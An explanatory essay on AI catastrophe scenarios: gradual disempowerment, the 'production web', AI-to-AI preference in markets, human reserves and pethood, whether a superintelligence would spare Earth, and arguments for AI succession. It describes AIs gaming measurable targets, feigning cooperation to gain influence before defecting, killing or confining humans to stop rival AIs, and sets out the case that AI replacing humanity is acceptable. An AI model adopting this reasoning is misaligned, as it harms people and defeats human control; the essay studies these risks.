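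People may also choose AI for company, because few humans have unlimited patience and affection. People learned to distrust spam slowly, and new kinds of manipulation could arrive faster than they learn to resist them.

People could lose influence over culture without human culture declining. Many Indigenous artists in North America use modern tools to make more elaborate work than before and share it more widely, yet their cultures have little influence over the countries they live in. Human culture as a whole could end up in the same position.

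### How one failure leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters may not be able to count on their governments to step in if firms stop serving people, because companies can influence the governments that regulate them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both law and public opinion.

A remedy in one area can also leave people with less power in another. Suppose automation cuts wages and the government replaces the lost income with a basic income paid from taxes on AI firms. People could still afford food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Officials who disliked a protest could threaten to stop the payments. Likewise, if voters asked the government to protect them from manipulative AI content, officials would gain power over what voters read. If voters instead took more direct control of the government,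 anyone who could manipulate public opinion would gain more power over policy.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps gradual disempowerment as a flowchart and concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, by managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's needs. A basic income would meet those needs but would not restore people's leverage.

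Courts and legislatures eventually restrained the tobacco companies, so one institution can correct another, but these examples show that people can't count on it.

### Measurable goals

Two earlier accounts reach similar conclusions by different arguments. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano starts from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trial and error, because it can check whether he did. But it can't learn to help Bob decide whether Alice would make the country better this way, because nobody can score the answer.

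Policing is one of his examples. To use invented numbers, suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 800. An AI told to reduce reports to 600 could prevent 250 burglaries, or it could make the reporting form so tedious that a quarter of the victims who would have reported give up. The second method may be much cheaper, and the official figures would be the same.

People would notice some of these tricks and choose better measures. Christiano expects this to work for a while, until the systems become too complicated for people to judge and AI takes over the job of improving the measures. Companies would report profits, investors would believe their money was having an effect, and citizens would feel safe. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, since for a time they really would be getting richer.

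The second half of his post describes a more violent ending. Some AIs may seek influence for its own sake, and behave well because that is the best way to get it. Once people could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once, these AIs would have no more reason to cooperate, and might ignore a general's orders, for example.

Christiano describes what would follow if people failed to build AIs that try to do what their users want, but gradual disempowerment does not require that failure.

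### The production web

Andrew Critch, who later wrote the taxonomy of omnicidal futures with Tsimerman, emphasizes competition. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a scenario in which software can manage a company. Firms that let it make decisions close deals faster, and their competitors have to do the same. Automated firms in mining, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, and robot makers join them, forming a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it.

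For years, the results look excellent. The former workers receive generous retirement packages and goods are very cheap. Competition lawyers have no case, because the law they rely on applies only when consumers are worse off. The firms stop using ordinary banks, so regulators lose the records they would need to see what is happening. By the time people agree that the firms no longer serve them, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The firms go on using up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen until humans cannot survive.

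Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, while stricter ones relent or decline. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she catches up. He thinks shutting down or fixing a single company would have as little effect, and that people would instead have to reduce the competitive pressure.

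The story is weakest on what the firms do with their output. Competition explains why they produce as much as they can, but a firm whose AI was loyal to its shareholders would still have to ask what the shareholders wanted. If they were short of water, it would buy them some. Neglect could set in if boards told their AIs to consult them less and less, to save time and keep up with rivals. For that neglect to end in suffocation, either the AIs would also have to say nothing about the danger, or every attempt at an agreement between firms would have to fail. The story therefore works only if the AIs are less loyal than they seem or the firms fail very badly at bargaining.

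### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) draws evidence from rentier states, countries whose governments live mainly on payments for a resource such as oil. Rulers of these countries often neglect schools and hospitals because their income doesn't depend on a healthy and educated workforce. This is part of what economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect everywhere. Companies would stop hiring at entry level and then lay off more senior staff, and governments and firms that earned their money from AI would lose their reason to invest in ordinary people.

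Equatorial Guinea fits the pattern well. Oil companies found a large field off its coast in 1995, and within about fifteen years the country's output per person was among the highest in Africa. President Teodoro Obiang took power in a coup in 1979 and held it throughout the boom. His family became extremely rich, while most of the population stayed poor and the government spent little on health and education.

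Norway is an exception. It has remained democratic since companies struck oil there in 1969, and has become one of the richest countries in the world. Its government saves its oil revenue in a public fund that owns shares abroad, and politicians limit annual withdrawals to roughly the fund's expected return.

Norway had competitive elections and independent courts before it had oil, while Equatorial Guinea was already a dictatorship under Obiang. Oil may have helped to keep him in power. If that difference explains how the two countries turned out, the effect of AI money will depend on how strong a country's institutions are when it arrives. Some people, including one reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse*, doubt the resource curse altogether.

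That is encouraging for established democracies, but the Norwegian state still depended on its citizens. Most of them worked outside the oil industry and paid high taxes, and the army needed recruits. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, which is easier than surviving when the state no longer needs any of its population. Even Obiang needed soldiers, and foreign companies whose customers earned wages. If AI replaced workers everywhere, rulers might need neither soldiers nor wage-earning customers.

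A government could also stop depending on taxpayers well before machines did most of the work. In 1900, nitrate and iodine made up 14% of Chile's economy but supplied half of the government's revenue. AI profits could similarly supply a large share of revenue if a few large companies were easier to tax than millions of workers.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a similar outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely extreme, and thinks AI might instead create abundance and unprecedented freedom.

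### Models that prefer text by models

People could also lose their place in markets if the AIs that choose products and suppliers prefer the way other AIs write. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis, Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) tested for this preference using human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models wrote their own versions, and the same five models then acted as buyers. Each buyer saw a human and an AI description of the same item and had to recommend one, with every pair shown in both orders.

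The prompts were meant to resemble what a real user might ask. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the product prompt told the model its client wanted a decision even if the options were more or less functionally identical.

An AI might prefer AI text simply because it is better, so the researchers gave people the same choice. These people didn't know which texts an AI had written, and they could also say they had no preference.

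| Item | AI writer | People picked the AI text | Models picked the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The difference is very large for products, moderate for papers, and small or absent for films. The human comparison is weak because it used only 13 research assistants, with six judging each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. Six people can't represent shoppers in general, although an unlucky choice of judges alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of 53 percentage points. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

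Models also tend to choose whichever text comes first, or sometimes second. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices and found that order decided about 40% of the items in a typical run. Because every pair appeared in both orders, this bias pulls the results towards 50%, which tends to hide a preference for AI text.

Żatuchin, who also works for the company Rankfor.AI, tested whether each model favours its own writing over other models' writing. He compared how often models chose each, after allowing for some models writing more attractively and some choosing AI text more readily. The difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be no such preference. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of 3.4 points or more. The models do share a general preference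 for AI writing.

This bias could exclude people without anyone intending it. Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, and only one uses AI to write its listing. Suppose also that human shoppers choose the human-written listing 60% of the time and AI assistants choose it 10% of the time, which are round numbers close to those for products. If half of all shoppers use assistants, the shop that writes its own listing gets 35% of the sales. If 90% do, it gets 15%. A shop that needs 30% to pay its rent closes once more than 60% of shoppers use assistants. Shoppers get the same lamp either way and have no reason to complain, so competition between assistants would do little to remove the bias.

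The owner can easily solve this by letting an AI rewrite the listing. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing so a "gate tax" on taking part in the market. Żatuchin's result suggests that the tax would be low, since one rewritten text should work with every model. She would have needed a different version for each model if each had favoured its own prose.

The tax would matter much more if people could not pay it. Laurito and colleagues describe a future in which only AI agents and the firms that own the best models can use those models. The agents would tend to choose one another's offers, and humans would lose sales, then savings, and then the means to compete. This would create something like Critch's production web, though nobody would have planned to leave humans out. This is still speculation, because the experiments measured single choices between descriptions and no market has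 worked this way.

### Falling birth rates

Humans could also dwindle because they have too few children. A population replaces itself if women have about 2.1 children each on average. At one child per woman, each generation is 1/2.1, or 48%, as large as the one before, and after n generations 8 billion people become

8 billion × (1/2.1)ⁿ.

That gives 3.8 billion people after one generation, 196 million after five and about 5 million after ten. At thirty years per generation, ten generations would take three centuries. The AI-run firms in the earlier growth example went from 1% to 99% of the economy in forty years. If AI displaces humans at all, it will probably do so long before a shortage of births could.

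The assumption of one child is also extreme. The world average is still slightly above two, though South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 in 2023. A low average can also hide groups that have many children. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to communities that average three children, and their descendants do the same. Those 8 million people would have about 280 million descendants after ten generations, far more than everyone else combined. Low birth rates could end humanity only if they spread to almost every community and stayed low.

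Some people expect artificial companions to speed the decline, because someone content with an AI partner may never look for a human one. Kulveit and colleagues report that AI romantic partners are becoming more common and that more people call chatbots close friends, but they give no data on births. South Korea's fertility rate dropped below one in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared, so companions can't explain that fall. AI might even raise birth rates if it made childcare and housework cheaper. If companions did prevent one birth in ten, a fertility rate of 1.0 would become 0.9. The next generation would then number 3.4 billion instead of 3.8 billion, and the tenth would number 1.7 million instead of about 5 million.

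Low birth rates may matter more for their effect on institutions than for their effect on population size. A country with fewer young people has fewer workers and recruits, so its employers and generals have more reason to use machines instead. Citizens would then lose their leverage sooner, when the world population was still in the billions.

### Whether people would see it and stop it

The main objection to all of these stories, raised earlier, is that people with good AI advisers would notice the drift and respond. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, made a version of this objection in a comment on *What failure looks like*. He thought a long period of gentle decline was unlikely, because people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and to undo most of the damage, such as the manipulation of social media users for clicks. If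 people had already lost the power to do that, he expected AIs to take nearly complete control soon.

Christiano partly agreed. In his replies under *What failure looks like*, he said he expected people to align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe, and that if they failed, perhaps a year would pass between losing control and an outright takeover. He had focused on the slow part because it was people's last chance to act.

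Christiano expects that some countries would see the problem and try to slow down, but would then fall behind economically and militarily. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he added that delegation becomes hard to reverse. Once people had handed their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they would have nobody else to do it, and the AIs could stop them from taking it back.

A country that puts its people ahead of growth may fall slightly or far behind its rivals, depending on how it does so. Suppose an economy run entirely by AIs grows by 30% a year if it reinvests everything. A country that gives 1% of its output to its citizens reinvests the other 99% and grows by 29.7%. After thirty years, its economy is still 93% as large as that of a rival that started at the same size and gave its citizens nothing. If another country keeps people in charge of every important decision,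 and this slows its growth to 10%, its economy is less than 1% as large as the rival's after thirty years.

In this invented example, paying people is cheap, but keeping them in control is ruinously expensive. A loyal AI adviser might therefore recommend keeping the payments and dropping the human checks, and a government that feared its neighbours might agree. Its citizens would be rich but could not ensure that the payments continued. This conclusion depends heavily on the cost of human control. If checking only the few most important decisions slowed growth from 30% to 29%, the country's economy would still be about 80% as large as its rival's after thirty years, and it could probably afford to keep people in charge.

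Countries could also agree to slow down together, so that none fell behind. Kulveit and colleagues favour requiring human oversight, taxing AI income and limiting what AIs may own, but they regard these measures mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the more people gain by evading it. If equally large countries all promised to grow at 10% a year and one secretly grew at 30%, it would be more than twice as large as each of the others after five years, so inspectors would have to catch it well before then.

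Good AI advisers could help with this too, by finding terms that every country would accept and spotting violations. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests as fast as other AIs operate. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that gradual scenarios also assume uninterrupted AI progress, and any pause would give negotiators more time.

To know how much time is left, governments would need measures they don't track now. Kulveit and colleagues propose recording AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AIs make, and how complicated new laws are for a human reader. A rise in these figures would be most useful as a warning while governments still needed taxpayers and soldiers, because those people could still insist on a response.

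## Reserves, exclusion zones and humans kept as pets

Sam Altman once feared that AI would colonise the universe and leave humans only the solar system. He agreed that this would amount to a nature reserve, but by 2023 he thought the idea was naive, Andersen reported in *Inside the Revolution at OpenAI* (2023), a profile for *The Atlantic*. In 2021, Altman had told the journalist Ezra Klein that intelligent systems would someday colonise the universe, and that it hardly mattered whether this took ten years or a hundred.

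The idea of a reserve for humans could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. AIs that could settle other stars might see no reason to leave people even one, or people might keep enough control over AI to settle the stars themselves. If people lose control of firms and governments, their fate would depend on the AIs or whoever directs them. An AI that set up a reserve would have noticed people and made some provision for them, unlike the builder in Goertzel's analogy, who evicts squirrels without thinking about them.

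### Enclosure, sanctuary and pethood

An exclusion zone is a region with a boundary between humans and AIs. The boundary can keep humans in, which makes the zone an enclosure, or keep AIs out, which makes it a sanctuary. Humans could also live among AIs as pets, with no boundary.

| Arrangement | Who may cross the boundary | What people still decide | Main danger to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | AIs, but not humans | Very little | The AIs may want only a few specimens |
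| Sanctuary | Perhaps humans, but not AIs | Their own laws and way of life | The AIs may break their promise |
| Pethood | There is no boundary | Small daily choices | The owner's idea of a good life may differ from theirs |

In the "zookeeper" scenario in *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines an all-powerful AI that keeps some humans for the same reasons that people keep pandas in zoos and old computers in museums. It feeds them, protects them and gives them enough stimulation to stay interesting. Tegmark expects their lives to be less fulfilling than they could be, because zoos suit visitors better than they suit pandas. In a version with a friendlier origin, developers build an AI to keep at least a billion people safe and happy. It confines them to a kind of happiness factory, with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and uses the rest of the Earth for other things.

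A zoo needs only enough animals to maintain a breeding population. If an AI kept 10,000 people, humanity would avoid extinction, but 99.9999% of the people now alive would not be among them. If AIs would find humans interesting, that is therefore a reason to expect the species to survive, but almost no reason for any particular person to expect to be kept.

Moravec's *Robot* (1999) proposes something closer to a sanctuary. He wanted taxes on robot companies to support biological humans on an Earth reserved for them. Anyone who wanted to enhance themselves far beyond human limits would have to leave for space, where there would be few rules. Humans would write these laws while they still could, and would build the companies to obey them.

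*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes walling off the Earth or the solar system for humans forever. Its author hopes that this promise would help people think clearly about the rest of the universe. Anyone who now suspects that the best future might contain no humans has a strong motive to reject the thought, because "It's hard to reason with a gun pointed at your head." The promise would help only people who believed it, and to believe it they would have to think that someone could still enforce it after AIs had become much stronger than humans.

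A sanctuary with no AI inside would also have drawbacks. Its inhabitants would have no AI doctors, and somebody would have to stop them from building their own AIs. If the AIs outside did not trust the inhabitants to refrain, they would have reason to send in inspectors, which would make the sanctuary more like an enclosure.

### Care without control

Altman returned to the subject at the New York Times's DealBook Summit in November 2026, where he appeared with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He said he didn't want to be a Labrador. Business Today quotes his next sentence as "I want my kids to be Labradors", but a "don't" is presumably missing, since he went on to say that people should keep the ability to make decisions, invent things and shape their own future. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he and Brockman agree that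 handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differ over how great the risk is and how to prevent it.

Labradors' owners usually love them, but people have also shaped what the dogs want. In 2016 Eleanor Raffan and colleagues at Cambridge found that about a quarter of Labradors carry a genetic change that makes them hungrier and fatter. About three-quarters of the assistance dogs they tested carried it, perhaps because dogs that are highly motivated by food are easier to train. An AI that kept people for many generations could likewise end up with people who were easy to satisfy. They might sincerely say they were happy, but that would not show whether their ancestors would have accepted the arrangement.

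Some people who build AI would settle for humans being kept as pets. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes meeting an employee of a large AI laboratory who expects superintelligence to rule over humanity permanently. He told her that he would prefer a different outcome but could see no other, and that this one was much better than everyone dying. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had found that many people there regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay written in a personal capacity, concedes that people might benefit tremendously if the machines held them in high regard.

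Altman and the laboratory employee may disagree more about the chance of avoiding pethood than about its value. Suppose keeping control of the future is worth 1, pethood 0.5 and extinction 0. Someone who could accept pethood or hold out for control, and who expected a failed attempt to end in extinction, should hold out only if the chance of success was above 50%. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that Altman rejects the idea that powerful AI cannot be aligned with human goals, so he presumably thinks the chance is good. The employee thinks nobody can stop superintelligence or control it once it exists.

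These figures leave out the possibility of changing one's mind. A family that gives a relative power of attorney can usually go to court if he abuses it, but pets have no such remedy. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* covers a podcast interview in which Altman named the irreversible loss of control to AI and one person, company or country becoming far too powerful as the two ways the technology could go badly wrong. In the second case, people could also be pets, but their owners would be human.

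### Hinton's mothers

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said that developers should stop trying to dominate AI and should give it something like maternal instincts. He said a baby and its mother were the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He expected a caring AI to keep its instincts even if it could rewrite itself, because it would not want people to die. He said he didn't know how to build such instincts.

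Comparing humans to a baby and the AI to its mother is better than comparing humans to pets in one respect, since a mother will often sacrifice her own interests for her child. However, a baby controls very little. It can wake its mother at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. She also expects it to grow up and stop needing her, whereas people would never catch up with a superintelligence unless it helped them enhance themselves. An AI that cared for people as a good mother does might want to give them that help.

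Maternal instincts evolved because a mother shares her genes with her children. AIs would have no such kinship with humans, as Hendrycks pointed out, so developers would have to build in the attachment. Competition among AIs could later wear it away.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing of the problem. She wanted AI that preserved people's dignity and agency, which is close to what Altman said he wanted for his children. Hinton's proposal does little for agency, but he was mainly trying to find a way for people to survive.

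### The price of sparing the Earth

Even an AI that cared very little about people might spare them if doing so cost almost nothing. A rough price is the share of the Sun's light that the Earth intercepts. From the Sun, the Earth looks like a small disc of radius R at a distance d, and sunlight spreads over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)².

With R at 6,371 kilometres and d at 149.6 million kilometres, this comes to about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and left a gap for the Earth would lose as much energy in a year as the Sun puts out in about a seventieth of a second. If it expected to use a thousand such stars, the loss would be a thousand times smaller as a share of the energy it expected to collect.

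Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed the inference from this number in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He put the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is about $77. Arnault would not notice the loss, but a stranger who asked him for $77 would probably get nothing, because Arnault would still need a reason to give it.

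Arnault is a slightly misleading example, because most people who ask him for $77 would not die without it. Many billionaires give away far more than that to save strangers' lives, and governments protect about a sixth of the world's land for the sake of nature. Yudkowsky's point still holds, though, because these gifts come from people who care at least a little about strangers or wildlife. Sparing humans would take so few of an AI's resources that it would need to care only a little to do so, but this doesn't show that it would care at all.

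How much an AI would lose by sparing the Earth also depends on when it does so. A superintelligence would start out on Earth and at first get nearly all its energy and materials there. To spare the planet during that period, it would have to move its industry into space before it had finished growing, which would take time. A patient AI with no rivals would lose little by the delay. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the part of the universe that people could ever reach shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year as distant galaxies recede, so an AI that set out a year late would lose about that much.

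An AI with rivals could lose a great deal by delaying. Suppose two AIs of equal size both double every year, and one pauses for a year to move its factories off the Earth and spare humans. It ends up half as large as the other, with a third of everything instead of half, so it loses a third of its expected wealth. The table lists this loss with the others, and Arnault's fortune for comparison.

| What sparing people involves | Share of the AI's wealth | Same share of $170 billion |
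|---|---|---|
| Leaving the Earth its sunlight | 4.5 in 10 billion | $77 |
| Setting out for other galaxies a year late | 2 in 10 billion | $34 |
| A one-in-a-million chance that people build a rival, which takes half of everything | 5 in 10 million | $85,000 |
| Pausing for a year while an equal rival doubles | 1 in 3 | $57 billion |

The figure for the chance of a human-built rival is invented, but the worry comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that the existing one would have good reason to prevent this. By the table's numbers, a tiny risk of a new competitor would matter about a thousand times more to the AI than the sunlight.

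Fear of new rivals gives an AI a reason to confine humans as well as to kill them. The AI could confiscate advanced chips and watch the few places capable of making them, which would take few of its resources if it already had those of a star. It would have more reason to kill people early on, while they could still stop it. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano said that the agents that attacked Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. According to the summary of the lectures, the main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

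### Heat

Sunlight alone would not keep people alive if AI industry stayed on the Earth, because machines turn the energy they use into heat. The Earth radiates heat into space at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Warming its surface by 10°C, from an average of about 288 kelvin (15°C), would increase that rate by a factor of about (298/288)⁴, or 1.15. The Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so machines would have to add about 18,000 terawatts of heat, some 900 times the power humanity uses now.

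If energy use grew from today's level by 30% a year, the rate in the earlier example of AI-run firms, it would reach that point in about 26 years. Less than ten years later, it would be enough to heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. This crude calculation leaves out changes in cloud and water vapour, but it shows that AIs could make the Earth uninhabitable without wanting anything that people own. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to run their machines as hot as they can without the machines failing, and to boil the oceans as a result.

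A swarm of solar collectors in space could harm the Earth too. A swarm outside the Earth's orbit would block the cold sky into which the planet sheds its heat. A complete shell at about the Earth's distance from the Sun would reach roughly 120°C, and the Earth inside it would be at least as hot. A swarm closer to the Sun would leave the Earth dark and kill crops, though the planet would stay fairly warm because the Sun's energy would still flow outwards as waste heat. An AI that wanted to preserve the Earth as it is would have to plan for both light and heat.

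An AI could keep people alive with a small fraction of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Humanity's total energy use is about a nine-thousandth of that sunlight. Growing everyone's food under electric lamps would raise the total to around a thousandth, assuming half the electricity became light and 1% of the light became food. An AI that wanted humans to survive, but didn't particularly care about forests or open skies, could house everyone indoors and use the rest of the planet. Enclosing people would therefore be the least resource-intensive way to spare them, and an AI that cared about them only slightly might well choose it.

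### Slight kindness

Paul Christiano thinks AIs are fairly likely to be slightly kind to humans. In exchanges with Soares in 2023, he argued that humans show some concern for weaker creatures, and that AIs which learn from humans could easily end up with a little of it. A tiny share of an AI's resources would be enough to keep people alive, but he did not expect this kindness to make the future good, since the AI could spend the rest on something worthless. Estimates he published the same year imply a 50% chance that an AI takeover, if it happened, would kill most people.

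Soares replied in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) that human kindness came from a particular history, which training an AI does not repeat. Our ancestors lived in small groups, relied on one another and found it easier to feel sympathy broadly than to work out whom it was useful to help. He also doubted that an AI with a small amount of something like kindness would apply it as people hope. It would have to care about the people who exist now and about what they want for themselves. Many similar kinds of concern would lead to other outcomes, just as someone who is fond of wolves may end up breeding Labradors.

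Other motives might lead an AI to spare people. It might suspect that it was in a test and that whoever ran the test would reward mercy. It might also expect to meet aliens who cared about humans and would pay to find them alive. Soares takes this second possibility seriously, but he thinks the AI could satisfy the aliens by recording people's brains before killing them. Whether that would count as sparing anyone depends on whether a person can survive as a recording, and an AI interested only in payment would adopt whichever answer the aliens accepted.

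In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes between deaths AIs might cause in order to seize power and deaths they might cause later as their industry spread. Slight kindness in the AIs would protect people much more against the later deaths than the earlier ones. An AI that has already won can be generous without risking defeat, but during the struggle even an AI that regretted the deaths might release a disease if it saw no safer way to win. Greenblatt calls his notes very speculative. His rough guess is that about half of humanity would die, on average across the ways a takeover might go.

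An expected death toll of half of humanity could mean a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that nobody does. It could also mean a 25% chance that everyone dies and a 75% chance that a third of humanity dies, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5. Extinction is half as likely in the second case. Greenblatt thinks that moderate disagreements over these numbers shouldn't change what people do, because humans would lose control of the future even if everyone survived.

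Christiano and Soares disagree mainly about what training puts into an AI, which calculations about sunlight can't settle. The calculations do show that the dispute matters most if a single AI faces no competition, because almost any concern for people would then be enough to save them. If several AIs are racing, or people can still fight back, a tiny amount of kindness would be far too small to outweigh the disadvantages of sparing people.

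### When the stronger side draws the line

People who survived a takeover would still need the AIs to leave them alone for a very long time. Humans have drawn many boundaries around weaker groups, and some of those boundaries have lasted.

North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, belongs to India and covers about 60 square kilometres. Its inhabitants, perhaps 50 to 200 people, have driven off most visitors with arrows. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Vidal Portman, took six of them to Port Blair. The two adults soon died of disease, and he sent the four children back with presents. India stopped its attempts at friendly contact in the 1990s and forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles. The islanders killed two fishermen in 2006 and the American missionary John Allen Chau in 2018, and India did not punish them. In 2025 police arrested another American who had landed on the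 island.

The boundary has held because the island has little that outsiders want, and because Indian officials and voters think its people should be left alone. The islanders' arrows deter missionaries but could not stop an army. In 1970 an Indian party landed and put up a stone tablet, which the islanders cannot read, declaring the island part of India.

The Jarawa, who live on larger islands nearby, have been less well protected. The authorities built a trunk road through their reserve. In 2002 India's Supreme Court ordered them to close that stretch, but traffic continued, and tourists used the road to look at the Jarawa. Under the same laws, India gave better protection to the people whose land was less conveniently located.

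Native American reservations show what can happen when reserved land becomes valuable. In an 1868 treaty, the United States promised the Sioux a large reservation that included the Black Hills. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed the Sioux more than $100 million for them. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back.

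Tribes lost most of their reservation land through legislation. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided land that tribes held in common into family plots and let the government sell the remaining "surplus" to settlers. Many families later lost their plots to debt, taxes or fraud. Tribal holdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy. That is a loss of 65%, or 2.2% a year, a rate that would halve a reserve every 31 years. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress could break its treaties with the tribes without their consent.

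Many supporters of the Dawes Act sincerely believed that private farms would help Native Americans prosper. This matters for Hinton's proposal and for the hopes of Teslo's acquaintance, because an AI that cared about people could break up their reserve for their own good. The end of the policy in 1934 is more encouraging, because officials and legislators came to see that it had failed even though Native Americans had little power to force the change.

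A promise from an AI might last longer than one from a government. Voters and ministers change their minds or die, while an AI with stable goals might keep its word for as long as it existed. It could also build separate machines solely to guard the boundary. But the promise would need to be extraordinarily reliable. If the chance that the AIs revoked it were 0.1% a year, the reserve would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes Altman arguing for merging with AI because two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict. If he was right, a boundary would last only until one side was able to take what the other had.

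### Whether a comfortable reserve would be a catastrophe

Even if the boundary held, and ten billion people lived well on a protected Earth for as long as the planet stayed habitable, most philosophers who study the worst risks to humanity would still call this an existential catastrophe, because their definitions concern what humanity could have become. Bostrom's definition, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), covers both the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

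The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If humans could have settled most of them, a reserve around one star would preserve less than a billionth of that potential, and its inhabitants could not recover the rest. On this view, the outcome would still be a catastrophe, although the inhabitants' comfort would make it much better than extinction.

The counterargument is that humanity would still have a large future if it kept only the Earth. The planet should remain habitable for roughly another billion years. If ten billion people lived on it at any time, each for 80 years, about 125 quadrillion people would be born, around a million times as many as have lived so far. Whether losing the galaxy would "drastically" reduce humanity's potential then depends on what one compares the reserve with. People may think the loss would be small if they doubt that humans would ever have settled other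 stars, or if they judge a civilisation by how well its members live and don't think that more of them is always better.

People already live contentedly in societies they don't steer. The roughly 400,000 Amish in North America farm, worship and raise large families while other people decide American foreign policy and build the country's AI. Few Amish would call their position a catastrophe. But they can vote, go to court and leave, as some of their children do. A sanctuary that let people run their own affairs and travel beyond it would be much closer to their situation than a zoo would.

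Bostrom's wording also covers AIs, because they too are Earth-originating intelligent life. If the AIs outside the reserve built something wonderful, he could count the potential as fulfilled, though not by humans. Ord's definition also allows this, because he says "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create. But if the AIs filled the galaxy with suffering or something worthless, even people living comfortably in the reserve could do nothing about it.

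## Whether AI successors would be an acceptable replacement

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for suitable AI successors to replace humanity. Its defenders include Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a way of training AIs by trial and error.

### The case for succession

In *Robot*, Moravec argued by analogy with parenthood. He called future machines humanity's progeny and its best long-term hope, and wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Most parents accept that their children will one day run the world without them, and many are proud when their children surpass them.

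Sutton recorded a talk called *AI Succession* for a 2023 conference in Shanghai. Announcing it, he wrote that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave his reasons in four steps: no organisation speaks for all of humanity or could impose one view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He thinks people should be proud of starting this transition.

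Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, calls an AI a "worthy successor" if it is so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His two main criteria are that the AI is conscious and that it keeps developing new abilities and forms of mind. An AI that filled the galaxy with copies of one product would fail the second, however intelligent it was. Faggella doesn't want laboratories to rush to build a successor, because he thinks a race would probably produce an unworthy one.

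Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. A being's worth depends on what it can experience, understand and do, and its species is irrelevant.
2. AIs could have far more of these qualities than humans.
3. Keeping such beings out of power would be selfish, or else futile because they will gain it anyway.

People should therefore prepare for succession and welcome it.

### Worth and replacement

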